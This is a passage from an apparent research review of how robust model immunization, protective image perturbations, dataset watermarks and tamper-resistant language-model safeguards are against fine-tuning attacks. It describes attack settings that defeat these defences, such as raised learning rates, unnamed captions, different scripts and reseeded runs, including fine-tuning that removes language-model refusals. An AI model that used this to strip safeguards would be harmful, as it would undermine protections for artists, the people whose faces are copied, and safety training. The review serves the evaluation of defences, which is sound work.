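*C* contains the text embeddings of the withheld concepts, and *O\** contains the outputs that the separate copies learned for them. The constraint makes the merged layer reproduce all these outputs. *C*_reg contains embeddings of ordinary concepts such as "artwork", for which the layer should behave as it did with the original weights, *W^p*. The problem has an exact, differentiable solution, so the defender can calculate how a change in the released weights would affect the merged attacker.

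In the original tests, MIMA worked well on objects that UCE had erased three at a time. After a LoRA attack, a classifier recognised the erased objects in 39.0% of pictures without MIMA and 1.4% with it. As in the IMMA tests, the attack pictures were new but came from the same generator and used the same prompt wording. Zheng and Yeh also tested MIMA against four fine-tuning methods on personal objects, using the same immunized weights each time. This is a reasonable check that MIMA works against more than one method, but it doesn't show what happens when an attacker changes the settings within a method.

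CLAMP addresses the length of the attack. Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, point out that earlier defences simulate short attacks, while a real one can run for thousands of steps. They try to make each harmful update smaller than the last. A geometric series shows why this would help. If the first update has length *s* and each later one is at most a fraction *q* of the one before, the whole run can move the weights by no more than

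$$s + qs + q^2 s + \dots = \frac{s}{1-q}$$

When *q* is 0.9, even an endless attack moves the weights at most ten times as far as its first step. Sarker and colleagues use shrinking updates to bound the attacker's progress beyond the steps they simulate. They also add a penalty that shapes the curvature of the loss in the directions a harmful attack would take.

However, they only claim that the updates shrink locally, and whether they shrink depends on the learning rate. In plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss with curvature *λ*, each update is |1 − *ηλ*| times as long as the previous one, where *η* is the learning rate. The updates shrink only while *ηλ* is between 0 and 2, so a tenfold increase in *η* can make them grow. Fine-tuning a diffusion model is much more complicated, but the example shows why a defence that works against long attacks may fail against attacks with larger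 steps.

### Changing one part of the attack

Li and colleagues ran the main tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with five artists' styles: Van Gogh, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng, Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan. The unchanged attack trained a rank-4 LoRA adapter on 20 generated pictures at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Each caption was "An artwork by" followed by the artist's name. At five points during training, they compared the output with 100 reference pictures and computed the similarity gap ratio (SGR), the percentage by which the defence lowers the attacker's similarity score. They averaged the SGRs over the five points and over CLIP, DINO and LPIPS.

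The table gives the average of their results over the five artists. A lower SGR means less protection:

| Change to the attack | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Pictures from a different generator | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Captions that don't name the artist | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Random noise added to the pictures | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Optimised changes to the pictures | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Different generator, captions and optimised changes together | 6.2 | 15.5 |
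| Learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.8 | 20.6 |
| Learning rate of 10⁻³ | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Altered starting weights (larger of two changes) | 8.1 | 9.6 |

The new pictures came from SDXL, a later image generator, using the same prompt. The new captions accompanied the original pictures and described the style's colours, subjects and brushwork without using a name. The new captions weakened IMMA more than the new pictures did for four of the five artists. The new pictures weakened CLAMP more than the new captions did, also for four of the five. The size of CLAMP's advantage over IMMA therefore depends on the test. Its average SGR is 14.5 points higher than IMMA's with the new captions but only 8 points higher with the new pictures.

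The caption result probably reflects how immunization changes the cross-attention layers. Li and colleagues found that immunization amplified the direction of the protected artist's name in the text embeddings 58 to 111 times, those of other artists' names 11 to 15 times, and random directions hardly at all. Much of the protection therefore seems tied to the name, leaving the style itself less well protected.

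Captions without an artist's name are also common. Automatic captioning software often describes what is in a painting without naming the artist, so someone who uses it to caption a folder of paintings could avoid part of the protection without knowing it exists.

Faint changes to the training pictures, optimised using the immunized model, lowered the SGR for every artist under both defences. Even cropping the pictures and scaling them back up lowered it for Kilian Eng, from 21.80 to 14.65 with IMMA and from 21.47 to 15.62 with CLAMP, although these results varied a lot between runs.

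### Larger steps and larger adapters

Raising the learning rate weakened IMMA more than any other single change. On Thomas Kinkade, its SGR fell from 18.43 at 10⁻⁴ to 5.36 at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.75 at 10⁻³. CLAMP kept more of its protection in some cases. On Kelly McKernan, for example, its SGR fell from 37.18 at the lowest rate to 23.76 at the highest.

MIMA had the worst result. Li and colleagues tested it on four groups of two or three artists, training one adapter for each group. Its mean SGR was 20.77 with the unchanged attack, 8.20 with the new captions and −5.30 at a learning rate of 10⁻³. At that rate, the immunized model imitated every artist in every group more closely than the undefended baseline did.

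A tester who uses the standard settings could easily miss this. In their work on erased concepts, Kim and colleagues took the same LoRA learning rate of 10⁻⁴ from the Diffusers library. They also found that higher rates brought suppressed content back faster.

Separate evidence indicates that the learning rate matters. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that no earlier defence in its main comparison withstood standard fine-tuning across learning rates, and it reports the same for IMMA, for both nudity and artists' styles. In the nudity test, 32 of an ESD model's 205 pictures had detected nudity before the attack. After LoRA fine-tuning, the average was 119 without IMMA and 62 with it. IMMA substantially reduced the attack's effect, but the number of pictures with nudity still nearly doubled.

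The effect of LoRA rank was more gradual. Li and colleagues tried higher ranks on two artists and left the learning rate at 10⁻⁴:

| LoRA rank | IMMA, Van Gogh | IMMA, McKernan | CLAMP, Van Gogh | CLAMP, McKernan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (unchanged) | 17.63 | 23.57 | 18.41 | 37.18 |
| 8 | 14.76 | 17.99 | 18.20 | 36.75 |
| 16 | 10.92 | 17.40 | 14.59 | 34.57 |
| 32 | 8.72 | 13.17 | 11.01 | 29.69 |

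Doubling the rank barely affected CLAMP, which still kept about four fifths of its SGR on McKernan at rank 32. A tester with little computing time would do better to try several learning rates before many ranks.

Changing the released weights before fine-tuning, without changing the model's output, lowered the SGR on Kinkade from 18.43 to 4.81 with IMMA and from 30.52 to 7.01 with CLAMP. The protection must therefore depend partly on how the weights represent the model's behaviour.

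Li and colleagues found similar weaknesses outside image generation. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) introduces a defence that slows harmful training by making the loss much more curved in some directions than in others. On image classifiers, the defence's SGR fell on all four datasets when the attacker switched from SGD to Adam, in one case from 35.58 to 10.09. On three language models, CLAMP kept the share of harmful answers below 5% after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but optimised changes to the training text raised it to 60–82%.

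*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) argues that uneven curvature may not be enough to slow harmful fine-tuning, because a steep loss near the released weights can still allow fast progress. The paper also argues that a realistic test must let the attacker control the hyperparameters within a training budget.

### Checking that the attacker gained

The SGR can also fall because a change to the attack damages both models. Li and colleagues applied the same changes to the undefended baseline and the immunized model. When they varied the learning rate, they also reported how each model's similarity score changed.

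These scores show that the attacker gained from the higher learning rate. On Kinkade with IMMA, the average similarity at the original rate was 0.738 for the baseline and 0.611 for the immunized model. Raising the rate to 10⁻³ barely changed the baseline, at 0.740, but brought the immunized model up to 0.734. Averaged over all five artists, the baseline lost 0.009 at the higher rate, while the immunized models gained 0.100 with IMMA and 0.127 with CLAMP.

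The same check makes MIMA's negative SGR less dramatic. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, the immunized models' scores rose by an average of 0.09 to 0.16 in the four groups, while the baselines' scores fell by 0.02 to 0.04. The immunized models finished ahead by only 0.007 to 0.066, so a good part of their lead came from the baselines getting worse. MIMA clearly gave no protection at this learning rate, but it is much less certain that it made the styles easier to learn.

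Li and colleagues say they report absolute scores beside every ratio, but for IMMA and CLAMP they give only ratios for the new pictures, new captions and higher ranks. The missing scores matter most for the new pictures, because the attacker trained on SDXL's version of a style while the test still measured similarity to pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Suppose the baseline scores 0.70 and the immunized model 0.56, which gives an SGR of 20. If training on SDXL pictures lowered the baseline's score to 0.62 but not the immunized model's, the SGR would fall to about 10 even though the attacker had gained nothing.

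The caption result has better support. In the MIMA tests, where the changes in absolute scores are available, the new captions raised scores by 0.01 to 0.03 on the baseline model and by 0.06 to 0.13 on the immunized one. The attacker's imitations therefore improved on both models, but much more on the immunized one.

Random noise serves as a control to test whether any faint disturbance to the pictures weakens immunization as much as the optimised changes do. The optimised changes gave a lower SGR than random noise for all five artists under both defences, which suggests that using the immunized model to compute them helped.

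In the diffusion tests, random and optimised noise had the same limit on how far a pixel could change. But the random changes were spread evenly within that limit, so their average size was about half the maximum. Optimised noise can push many more pixels to the limit, so some of its advantage may come from making larger changes. For the classifiers, Li and colleagues used a stricter control in which random noise moved every pixel by the full amount.

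### Combined changes and differences between runs

Li and colleagues combined the SDXL pictures, the new captions and the optimised picture changes. The combination gave a lower SGR than any of these changes alone in seven of the ten pairings of a defence with an artist, and tied for the lowest in an eighth.

IMMA on Tyler Edlin was a clear exception, because the captions alone reduced the SGR more than the combined attack did. The captions reduced it from 18.62 to 8.98, and the combined attack reduced it to 12.91. The difference of almost four points is more than twice the standard deviation between runs of either attack. With CLAMP on McKernan, new pictures alone gave an SGR of 29.88 and the combined attack gave 31.92, but that difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

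Li and colleagues don't explain why the combination did worse on Edlin. The optimised changes may have interfered with what the model learned from the new captions, or SDXL's imitations of Edlin may have been poor examples. Running only the combined attack would have overestimated IMMA's protection in this case, so testers should run the single changes too, even if they care only about the strongest attack.

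Variation between runs also makes some averages hard to interpret. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, CLAMP had a mean SGR of 6.70 on Edlin with a standard deviation of 11.89, compared with a standard deviation of 0.06 under the unchanged attack. A single run at the higher learning rate could therefore have suggested strong protection or none.

An attacker can exploit this unpredictability by repeating the attack, so an average can make a defence look safer than it is. If the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 6.70 and a standard deviation of 11.89, about 29% of runs would fall below zero, leaving no protection. Three attempts would then give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one such run. These percentages are rough because Li and colleagues don't state how many random seeds they used.

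Several other results cannot be distinguished from zero. IMMA's score of 0.75 on Kinkade has a standard deviation of 2.98. Its score of −1.53 on McKernan under the combined attack has a standard deviation of 1.57, so it is weak evidence that the immunized model had become more vulnerable than the baseline. The overall pattern is much better supported than these individual scores, because every change to the pictures or captions lowered the SGR for all five artists under both defences.

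### Defenders who prepare for the change

A defender who expects different captions or learning rates could include them in the simulated attack. Li and colleagues tried both, and neither restored the protection.

For the captions, they trained IMMA with five phrases, such as "A painting by" followed by the artist's name, each used for four of the 20 pictures. Averaged over the five artists, the SGR was 18.8 against the unchanged attack and 8.8 against captions without the name. Ordinary IMMA had scored 20.0 and 9.1, so the extra phrases didn't help.

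This is a weak test of what a prepared defender could do, because all five phrases used in the defender's training included the artist's name and the attack captions left it out. The result is not surprising, given how strongly immunization had singled out the name. A fairer test would include descriptions without names in the defender's training and then attack with different descriptions. Such a defence might do more damage to the model's other outputs, since a description of Van Gogh's style also fits many works by other painters.

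The learning-rate test is more troubling for the defences. Li and colleagues retrained IMMA and CLAMP with the simulated attacker at 3 × 10⁻⁴, then attacked them at exactly that rate:

| Learning rate in immunization | Learning rate in attack | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10⁻⁴ | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Original | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.8 | 20.6 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 | 14.7 |

Matching the learning rate did not restore most of the protection, which suggests that attacker mismatch was not the whole problem. IMMA did about as badly as before, and CLAMP did worse on all five artists.

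A plausible explanation is that the higher learning rate makes the attack stronger as well as unfamiliar. This wouldn't show in the undefended baseline if that model had already learned the style about as well as it could at the lower rate. Alternatively, the rest of the immunization recipe may not have suited the new rate, in which case a defender who retuned everything might do better.

A defence may fail because an attack differs from those used in its training or because the attack is stronger. Training on more varied attacks should help against unfamiliar ones, but it may not help much if the defence can't withstand large steps at all. A tester could separate these explanations by training the defence at a high learning rate and attacking it at a low one. If the protection still fell, greater attack strength would be an unlikely reason. Li and colleagues only increased the learning rate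 and rank, so their results could reflect mismatch, strength or both. The ResAlign experiment with LoRA and full fine-tuning gives cleaner evidence of mismatch, because each version of the defence did worse against the method missing from its training.

### How far the findings extend

The attacks on styles used no real paintings. The training pictures for the unchanged attack and the reference pictures came from Stable Diffusion v1.4, and the new pictures came from SDXL. The scores therefore measure how well an attacker recovers Stable Diffusion v1.4's version of an artist's style. That version may be accurate for Van Gogh but vague for a less famous illustrator. An attacker who trained on scans of real work could imitate the artist better and still get a lower score.

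One classifier test suggests that the difference between generated and real pictures can matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues immunized a classifier using generated pictures and attacked it with real photographs, the SGR was 6.71 on a dataset of cars, compared with 20.99 when the immunization had also used real photographs. If the same holds for diffusion models, a defender who relies on generated paintings would be badly prepared for an attacker with real ones. An experiment with scanned artworks would be much better evidence than an analogy with classifiers.

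The test also uses an old base model, Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 2022. This makes the results comparable with the original IMMA and MIMA tests, but gives little indication of how immunization would work on a model released now.

The title *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* is broader than these tests can support. The tests are strong evidence against relying on IMMA or MIMA. The results for CLAMP are more mixed, since it kept substantial protection for some artists under several of the changes. The test of CLAMP is unlikely to have been careless or hostile, because Chris Thomas co-wrote both this study and the CLAMP paper.

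The tests also leave out ResAlign and Patronus, which are the obvious candidates to do better because they train on many fine-tuning settings. ResAlign's results on harmless data barely changed with the learning rate, but nobody has tested it against these attacks on artists' styles. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports that its own method, SpecDef, holds up across learning rates if the defender makes it strong enough. The failure of three methods with narrower training therefore doesn't justify ruling out immunization altogether.

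In an appendix, Li and colleagues acknowledge that substantial protection remains in some configurations, and they suggest testing more artists, concepts and datasets. Adding harmless fine-tuning runs would be equally useful. Li and colleagues say that a good defence must leave harmless fine-tuning easy, but they don't measure this here. Without that measurement, CLAMP's higher SGR could mean that it protects the styles better than IMMA, or that it makes the model harder to fine-tune on anything.

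## Protected images tested against other fine-tuning methods

Publishers apply erasure and immunization to the model. When an artist protects pictures instead, the attacker fine-tunes an ordinary model on them, and the undefended baseline is the same model fine-tuned the same way on the original pictures.

### How a program computes protective noise

A protective perturbation is a small change *δ* to a picture *x*. To find a harmful *δ*, the program needs a diffusion model to try it on. It can't know which model the attacker will use, so it works on a stand-in called the surrogate. A common aim is to make the surrogate's noise-prediction loss on the altered picture as large as possible:

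$$\delta^\star = \arg\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta_s;\, x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \eta$$

Here *θ_s* stands for the surrogate's weights, and *η* limits how far any pixel value may move, which keeps the change hard to see. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeats three steps:

1. The program calculates how each pixel value affects the surrogate's loss.
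2. It moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It trims any change that exceeds *η*.

Glaze and Mist, two popular tools for artists, target a different part of the model, the encoder, which compresses a picture into a latent. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that these tools alter a painting so that its latent decodes to a picture in another style.

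Noise computed on a surrogate with fixed weights doesn't account for how fine-tuning will change the model. *Anti-DreamBooth* therefore keeps fine-tuning its surrogate while it computes the noise. This surrogate serves the same purpose as the simulated attacker in immunization, except that the defender changes the pictures in response.

*DLADiff* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds another surrogate, fine-tuned in advance on clean photographs of the person. After fine-tuning, its attention maps, which record the parts of a picture it links to each word, concentrate on the eyes, nose and mouth. *DLADiff* computes noise that pushes the changing surrogate's maps away from this pattern, then alternates between raising the noise-prediction loss and running more DreamBooth training on the altered pictures.

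The resulting noise is fitted to one base model, one training method and one caption. A different method trains different weights, and the program did not calculate the noise's effect on those. Some mismatch with the attacker's setup is therefore almost unavoidable.

### The Anti-DreamBooth protocol

The *Anti-DreamBooth* test set has become a common starting point. It covers 50 people from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and 50 from VGGFace2, a face-recognition dataset. It includes 12 to 15 portraits of each person, all 512 by 512 pixels.

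Jia and colleagues protect four portraits per person and attack with DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using a batch size of 4, 400 iterations and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the attack uses only these four portraits, the model trains on each one 400 times. They chose these settings for the strong likeness produced from unprotected photographs, which is a sensible way to make sure the attack works.

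The main comparison includes two other protections, DisDiff and Anti-diffusion. A face-recognition network scores how closely the generated faces match the real person, so a lower score means better protection. The surrogate's caption was "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is the rare word. The "new prompt" columns use "a dslr portrait of sks person" instead:

| Protection | CelebA-HQ, same prompt | CelebA-HQ, new prompt | VGGFace2, same prompt | VGGFace2, new prompt | LoRA | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
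|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.580 | 0.364 | 0.521 | 0.397 | 0.433 | Not given |
| Mist | 0.516 | 0.368 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.388 | 0.313 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.452 | 0.328 | 0.300 | 0.265 | 0.280 | 0.323 |
| DisDiff | 0.241 | 0.322 | 0.362 | 0.375 | 0.306 | 0.076 |
| Anti-diffusion | 0.425 | 0.350 | 0.318 | 0.329 | 0.298 | 0.139 |
| DLADiff | 0.096 | 0.264 | 0.263 | 0.310 | 0.199 | 0.031 |

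DLADiff cut the similarity on CelebA-HQ by 83% with the surrogate's own prompt but by only 27% with the new prompt, partly because the attack on unprotected pictures had also become weaker. Mist and Anti-DreamBooth both protected pictures better than DLADiff on VGGFace2 with the new prompt. The prompt is not used in the fine-tuning, but an attacker can try as many prompts as they like.

The choice of faces mattered as much as it did in the ResAlign comparison. With the surrogate's prompt, DisDiff was the second-best protection on CelebA-HQ and the worst on VGGFace2, while Mist's rankings were the reverse.

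Some pictures may also be usable despite the low averages. On CelebA-HQ with the surrogate's prompt, a detector still found a face in 20% of the pictures from models trained on portraits protected by DLADiff. Jia and colleagues don't state how they score a picture without a face. If it counts as zero, the detected faces would average about 0.48, not far below the unprotected result. An attacker who generated 20 pictures could then discard the failures and keep about four.

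DLADiff also protected best against LoRA, but by a smaller margin. It cut the similarity by 54%, compared with 35% for Anti-DreamBooth. This is evidence that its protection transfers to another method. However, Jia and colleagues don't name the face collection or give the LoRA rank, learning rate or number of steps, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test was.

Most of the protections seem stronger on Stable Diffusion 1.5 than on 2.1. But there is no result for unprotected pictures, so the attack itself may have worked less well on the older model. A detector also flagged 73% of the pictures from the DLADiff test as unsafe. Standard software for Stable Diffusion 1.5 replaces flagged pictures with black ones by default, so if that filter was on, it may have removed some faces that an attacker would have seen.

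Some newer tools copy a face from a single photograph without fine-tuning. Against one of them, the four older protections all left a similarity of about 0.41 on CelebA-HQ. DLADiff reduced it to 0.039, but only with an extra layer of noise computed against face-recognition networks.

### The same pictures under several methods

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbing Attention Gives You More Bang for the Buck*, tested three protections against four fine-tuning methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1. One of the protections was their own, CAAT. They used four photographs each of ten people from CelebA-HQ and ran every method at its default settings. The last four columns give the similarity of the generated faces to the real ones:

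| Method | Steps | Learning rate | No protection | Anti-DreamBooth | Mist | CAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom Diffusion | 250 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| DreamBooth | 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| SVDiff | 500 | 10⁻³ | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Textual inversion | 1,500 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The default learning rates differ by a factor of 2,000. The methods train different parts of the model, so their rates aren't directly comparable. One shared rate would barely train the model with some methods and probably ruin it with others. A tester who varies the learning rate should therefore start from each method's own default.

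The defaults for a single method vary too. Xu and colleagues ran DreamBooth at a tenth of the learning rate used in the DLADiff tests, with one picture per step instead of four. Even so, Anti-DreamBooth cut the similarity by 23% in their tests and by 22% on CelebA-HQ in the DLADiff tests. Mist cut it by 38% in their tests but only 11% on CelebA-HQ in the DLADiff tests, probably because Xu and colleagues allowed Mist a much larger noise limit. Comparing the three protections in this table with each other is also risky because their noise limits differ.

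Comparing fine-tuning methods on the same protection is safer. Anti-DreamBooth cut the similarity score by 68% against textual inversion and by 8% against Custom Diffusion. The true gap is probably wider, because the scores leave out pictures without a detectable face, and half of the pictures from textual inversion on Anti-DreamBooth's images had none.

A surrogate that resembles the attack doesn't guarantee protection. CAAT trains the same kind of cross-attention weights as Custom Diffusion while it computes its noise, but by face similarity it protected images less well against Custom Diffusion than against the other three methods.

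Xu and colleagues also mixed clean and protected photographs. When two of the four were clean, DreamBooth reached a similarity of 0.50, almost the same as the 0.52 it reached without protection. They still describe CAAT as robust with two or more protected pictures, and a measure of overall picture quality did get clearly worse. But similarity matters more to someone worried about fake photographs of themselves.

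A larger test of one base model and several methods comes from Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*. They photographed ten objects five times each, including some that a model is unlikely to have met in training, and computed the noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5. AdvDM and SDS raise the noise-prediction loss, while the encoder attack moves a picture's latent towards that of an unrelated picture. The table gives the similarity between generated and real pictures, measured with DINOv2, a network that extracts image features:

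| Fine-tuning method | Clean pictures | AdvDM | SDS | Encoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Custom Diffusion, no augmentation | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Custom Diffusion, its own augmentation | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Textual inversion on SDXL | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The three perturbations look equally good when tested only against textual inversion. Against LoRA, SDS loses nearly all its effect, while the encoder attack keeps most of its effect. Custom Diffusion varies the training pictures to improve learning, and this augmentation removes most of the encoder attack's protection too. An attacker could therefore defeat the protection just by running the method as intended.

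Textual inversion was the easiest method to block in both studies, even though they used different pictures, perturbations and similarity measures. This is probably because it leaves the network unchanged. In the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, that network was the same as the surrogate, so it could not adapt to the noise. A developer who reports only textual inversion results is therefore showing the defence at close to its best.

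The surrogate's base model also matters. AdvDM's noise worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1, reducing similarity to 0.10 from 0.41 for clean pictures, but had no effect on SDXL. Styborski and colleagues are unsure why. Xu and colleagues also found that CAAT's protection carried over from version 2.1 to versions 1.4 and 1.5, this time with unprotected baselines. Transfer between these early versions is thus a fairly mild test and provides little evidence about newer designs.

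Learning rate and training length made little difference to the strongest perturbations. Styborski and colleagues varied the learning rate for textual inversion from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻³, with three schedules and between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Similarity never rose above 0.12 with AdvDM or 0.11 with the encoder attack. By contrast, IMMA lost most of its protection at higher learning rates, but Styborski's experiment covered only textual inversion.

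The same experiment shows how a weak attack can distort a comparison. With the lowest learning rate, 1,000 steps and a constant schedule, similarity was only 0.14 for clean pictures and 0.11 for pictures protected with AdvDM. The noise appears to cut similarity by 21%, compared with 77% at the default settings. The drop is smaller because the attack learned almost nothing from either set of pictures, not because the protection was worse.

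Styborski and colleagues found that protective noise acts mainly at particular noise levels and shifts learning away from the object towards the rest of the image. An attack that adjusts training to this pattern reached an average similarity of 0.46 on protected images from a larger collection, the same as ordinary textual inversion on clean ones.

### When a different script weakens Glaze

Two testers can also get different results from what looks like the same kind of attack. Before trying to get around Glaze, Hönig and colleagues found that it protected much less well than its developers had reported. After the developers shared their fine-tuning script, Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to small differences between that script and their own, mainly in the software library, model and hyperparameters.

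Hönig and colleagues used a standard public script that was not designed to defeat Glaze. Several things changed at once, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. The script also imitated *unprotected* art better, so the attack was stronger as well as different. Either explanation is a problem for artists, because they can't control which script a forger uses.

They also criticise earlier evaluations. Some tested the tools against outdated or poorly chosen methods for cleaning up pictures, which made the protections look robust. The evaluations also used different artists, prompts and training setups, and some relied on automatic similarity scores that are unreliable for judging style.

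Their own test used one script and one base model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, for Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They attacked each tool with ordinary fine-tuning and with four methods that process the pictures using existing software, making 15 combinations. The test covered the styles of five historical and five contemporary artists, with 18 training pictures per artist and ten prompts. The contemporary artists were important because the model was unlikely to have already learned their styles. All the training pictures were protected, which may make forgery harder than it would be with a real collection.

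Human judges recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then compared pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair came from an attack on protected art, and the other from ordinary fine-tuning on the same artist's unprotected art. The judges rated quality and style in separate studies. If an attack removed the protection completely, the judges should prefer its picture about half the time.

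Every question in this design includes the undefended baseline, and a separate study had confirmed that fine-tuning on unprotected art worked. Hönig and colleagues conclude that forgers can easily bypass all three tools and that the best attacks can match the quality of fine-tuning on unprotected art.

The judges were not artists. Glaze's developers have argued that such judges may lack artistic expertise, and an artist might notice flaws in an imitation that other people miss. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary viewers are potential customers, so an imitation that convinces them can still take work away from an artist. They had tried to recruit artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools.

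The developers of Glaze had also criticised an earlier attack on it for relying on automatic scores and for performing poorly on contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues addressed both criticisms with their user study and choice of artists. After they disclosed their results, the developers released Glaze 2.1, designed to resist the specific attacks in the study. The new version may help protect new pictures, but it can't change copies that a forger has already saved. It is also unclear how well Glaze 2.1 would resist a script or processing method outside the study.

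### One watermark test across four methods

Dataset watermarks are meant to reveal where a model's training data came from, not to prevent fine-tuning, but they face a similar problem. The owner hides a mark in their pictures, hoping it will reappear in the output of any model trained on them. The watermark fails if a detector can't find it there.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models*, tested four watermarks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each under the same 24 fine-tuning setups. The setups combined four methods (standard text-to-image fine-tuning, LoRA, DreamBooth and textual inversion), a frozen or trained text encoder, and three kinds of images (faces, Pokémon and paintings).

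DiffusionShield's detection rate stayed close to 100% almost everywhere, and SIREN's stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. A tester could have learned this from almost any single run. The results for DIAGNOSIS were much less predictable:

| Pictures and text encoder | Text-to-image | LoRA | DreamBooth | Textual inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, frozen | 64% | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Faces, trained | 92% | 46% | 84% | 50% |
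| Pokémon, frozen | 84% | 94% | 70% | 70% |
| Pokémon, trained | 98% | 96% | 18% | 44% |

Training the text encoder raised DreamBooth's detection rate from 20% to 84% on faces but lowered it from 70% to 18% on Pokémon. All the scores are even numbers, so each test probably used 50 pictures, which would give a standard error of up to seven percentage points. Changes this large are unlikely to be sampling noise, though they could reflect differences between training runs. On faces, training the encoder increased the score for all four methods, although Wang and colleagues state that it significantly reduces DIAGNOSIS's accuracy.

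WatermarkDM's detection rate depended on the fine-tuning method, so the owner of the paintings could trace copies made with some methods more reliably than others. With the encoder frozen, the rate on paintings was 91% after text-to-image fine-tuning or textual inversion, 71% after LoRA and 51% after DreamBooth.

The benchmark's weakness is how it sets training length. Wang and colleagues report using 50 fine-tuning steps, but also say that each method used its original default settings and converged. These statements conflict for textual inversion, which Gal and colleagues originally ran for 5,000 steps. If every method stopped at 50, the results may show how quickly each one picks up a watermark rather than what an ordinary user would get.

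The benchmark also gives no detection rates for models trained on unmarked pictures. A detector that reported a watermark in almost everything would score close to 100% here, so an owner could not use DiffusionShield's results to accuse anyone without that control. Wang and colleagues test deliberate removal and claim that their method can erase dataset watermarks completely, but DiffusionShield's detection rate stayed at 98% or higher in their own tests.

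## What language-model evaluations show about searching attack settings

Most of the tests on diffusion models described so far used a list of attacks fixed in advance. Large language models with published weights are similarly vulnerable, because a little fine-tuning can make them answer requests they were trained to refuse. Researchers who study them have started to search automatically for the strongest attack settings against each model, and their results show how much a fixed list can miss.

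### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The defences are close relatives. GIFT's representation noising came from RepNoise, a 2024 defence for language models. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced another, TAR, which has the same two levels as immunization:

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{TR}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

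In each round, the program draws a few simulated attacks, fine-tunes the current weights *θ* with each, and computes a safety loss *L_TR* on the attacked models. A second loss, *L*_retain, keeps the model useful, and the two *λ*s set the balance between the losses. As in ResAlign, the defender minimizes the average safety loss over the simulated attacks rather than the worst-case loss. Tamirisa and colleagues also cite 2024 work that extended this kind of training to diffusion models.

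The choice of safety loss affected when an attack failed. If the defender raised the attacker's loss, as IMMA does, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but soon fell again. A tester who stopped after those first few steps would have judged the defence a success. Training the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over many possible words eventually held the attacker back through all 64 simulated steps.

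The comparison is weaker in other respects. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, but a similarity score for pictures has no obvious threshold for a good enough imitation. Language-model attacks often use hundreds or thousands of examples, while someone copying a face may have only four photographs, so the choice of photographs could matter as much as any setting. The usual methods for images, such as DreamBooth and textual inversion, also have their own default learning rates, and a range that suits a language model may be useless for them.

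A language model that refuses a request can often still answer it, so fine-tuning only has to remove the refusal. But someone imitating an obscure illustrator may have to teach a diffusion model the style from scratch. The search methods in these evaluations are therefore more useful for testing diffusion-model defences than the success rates they report.

### What TAR's 26 attacks missed

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the TAR defence with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which varied the data, learning rate, schedule, optimizer and batch size. One test used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, on which random guessing would score 25%. After the attacks, the model defended with TAR averaged 35.2% accuracy, compared with 61.3% for the best rival defence and 70.5% for the undefended model. TAR also reduced accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

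Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then repeated parts of the original evaluations of TAR and RepNoise with small changes:

| Change to the evaluation | Defence | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs with different random seeds | TAR | Two attacks failed and a third reached about 45% accuracy | The best run of each attack exceeded 60% |
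| Five runs with shuffled training data | RepNoise | The defence held | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model |
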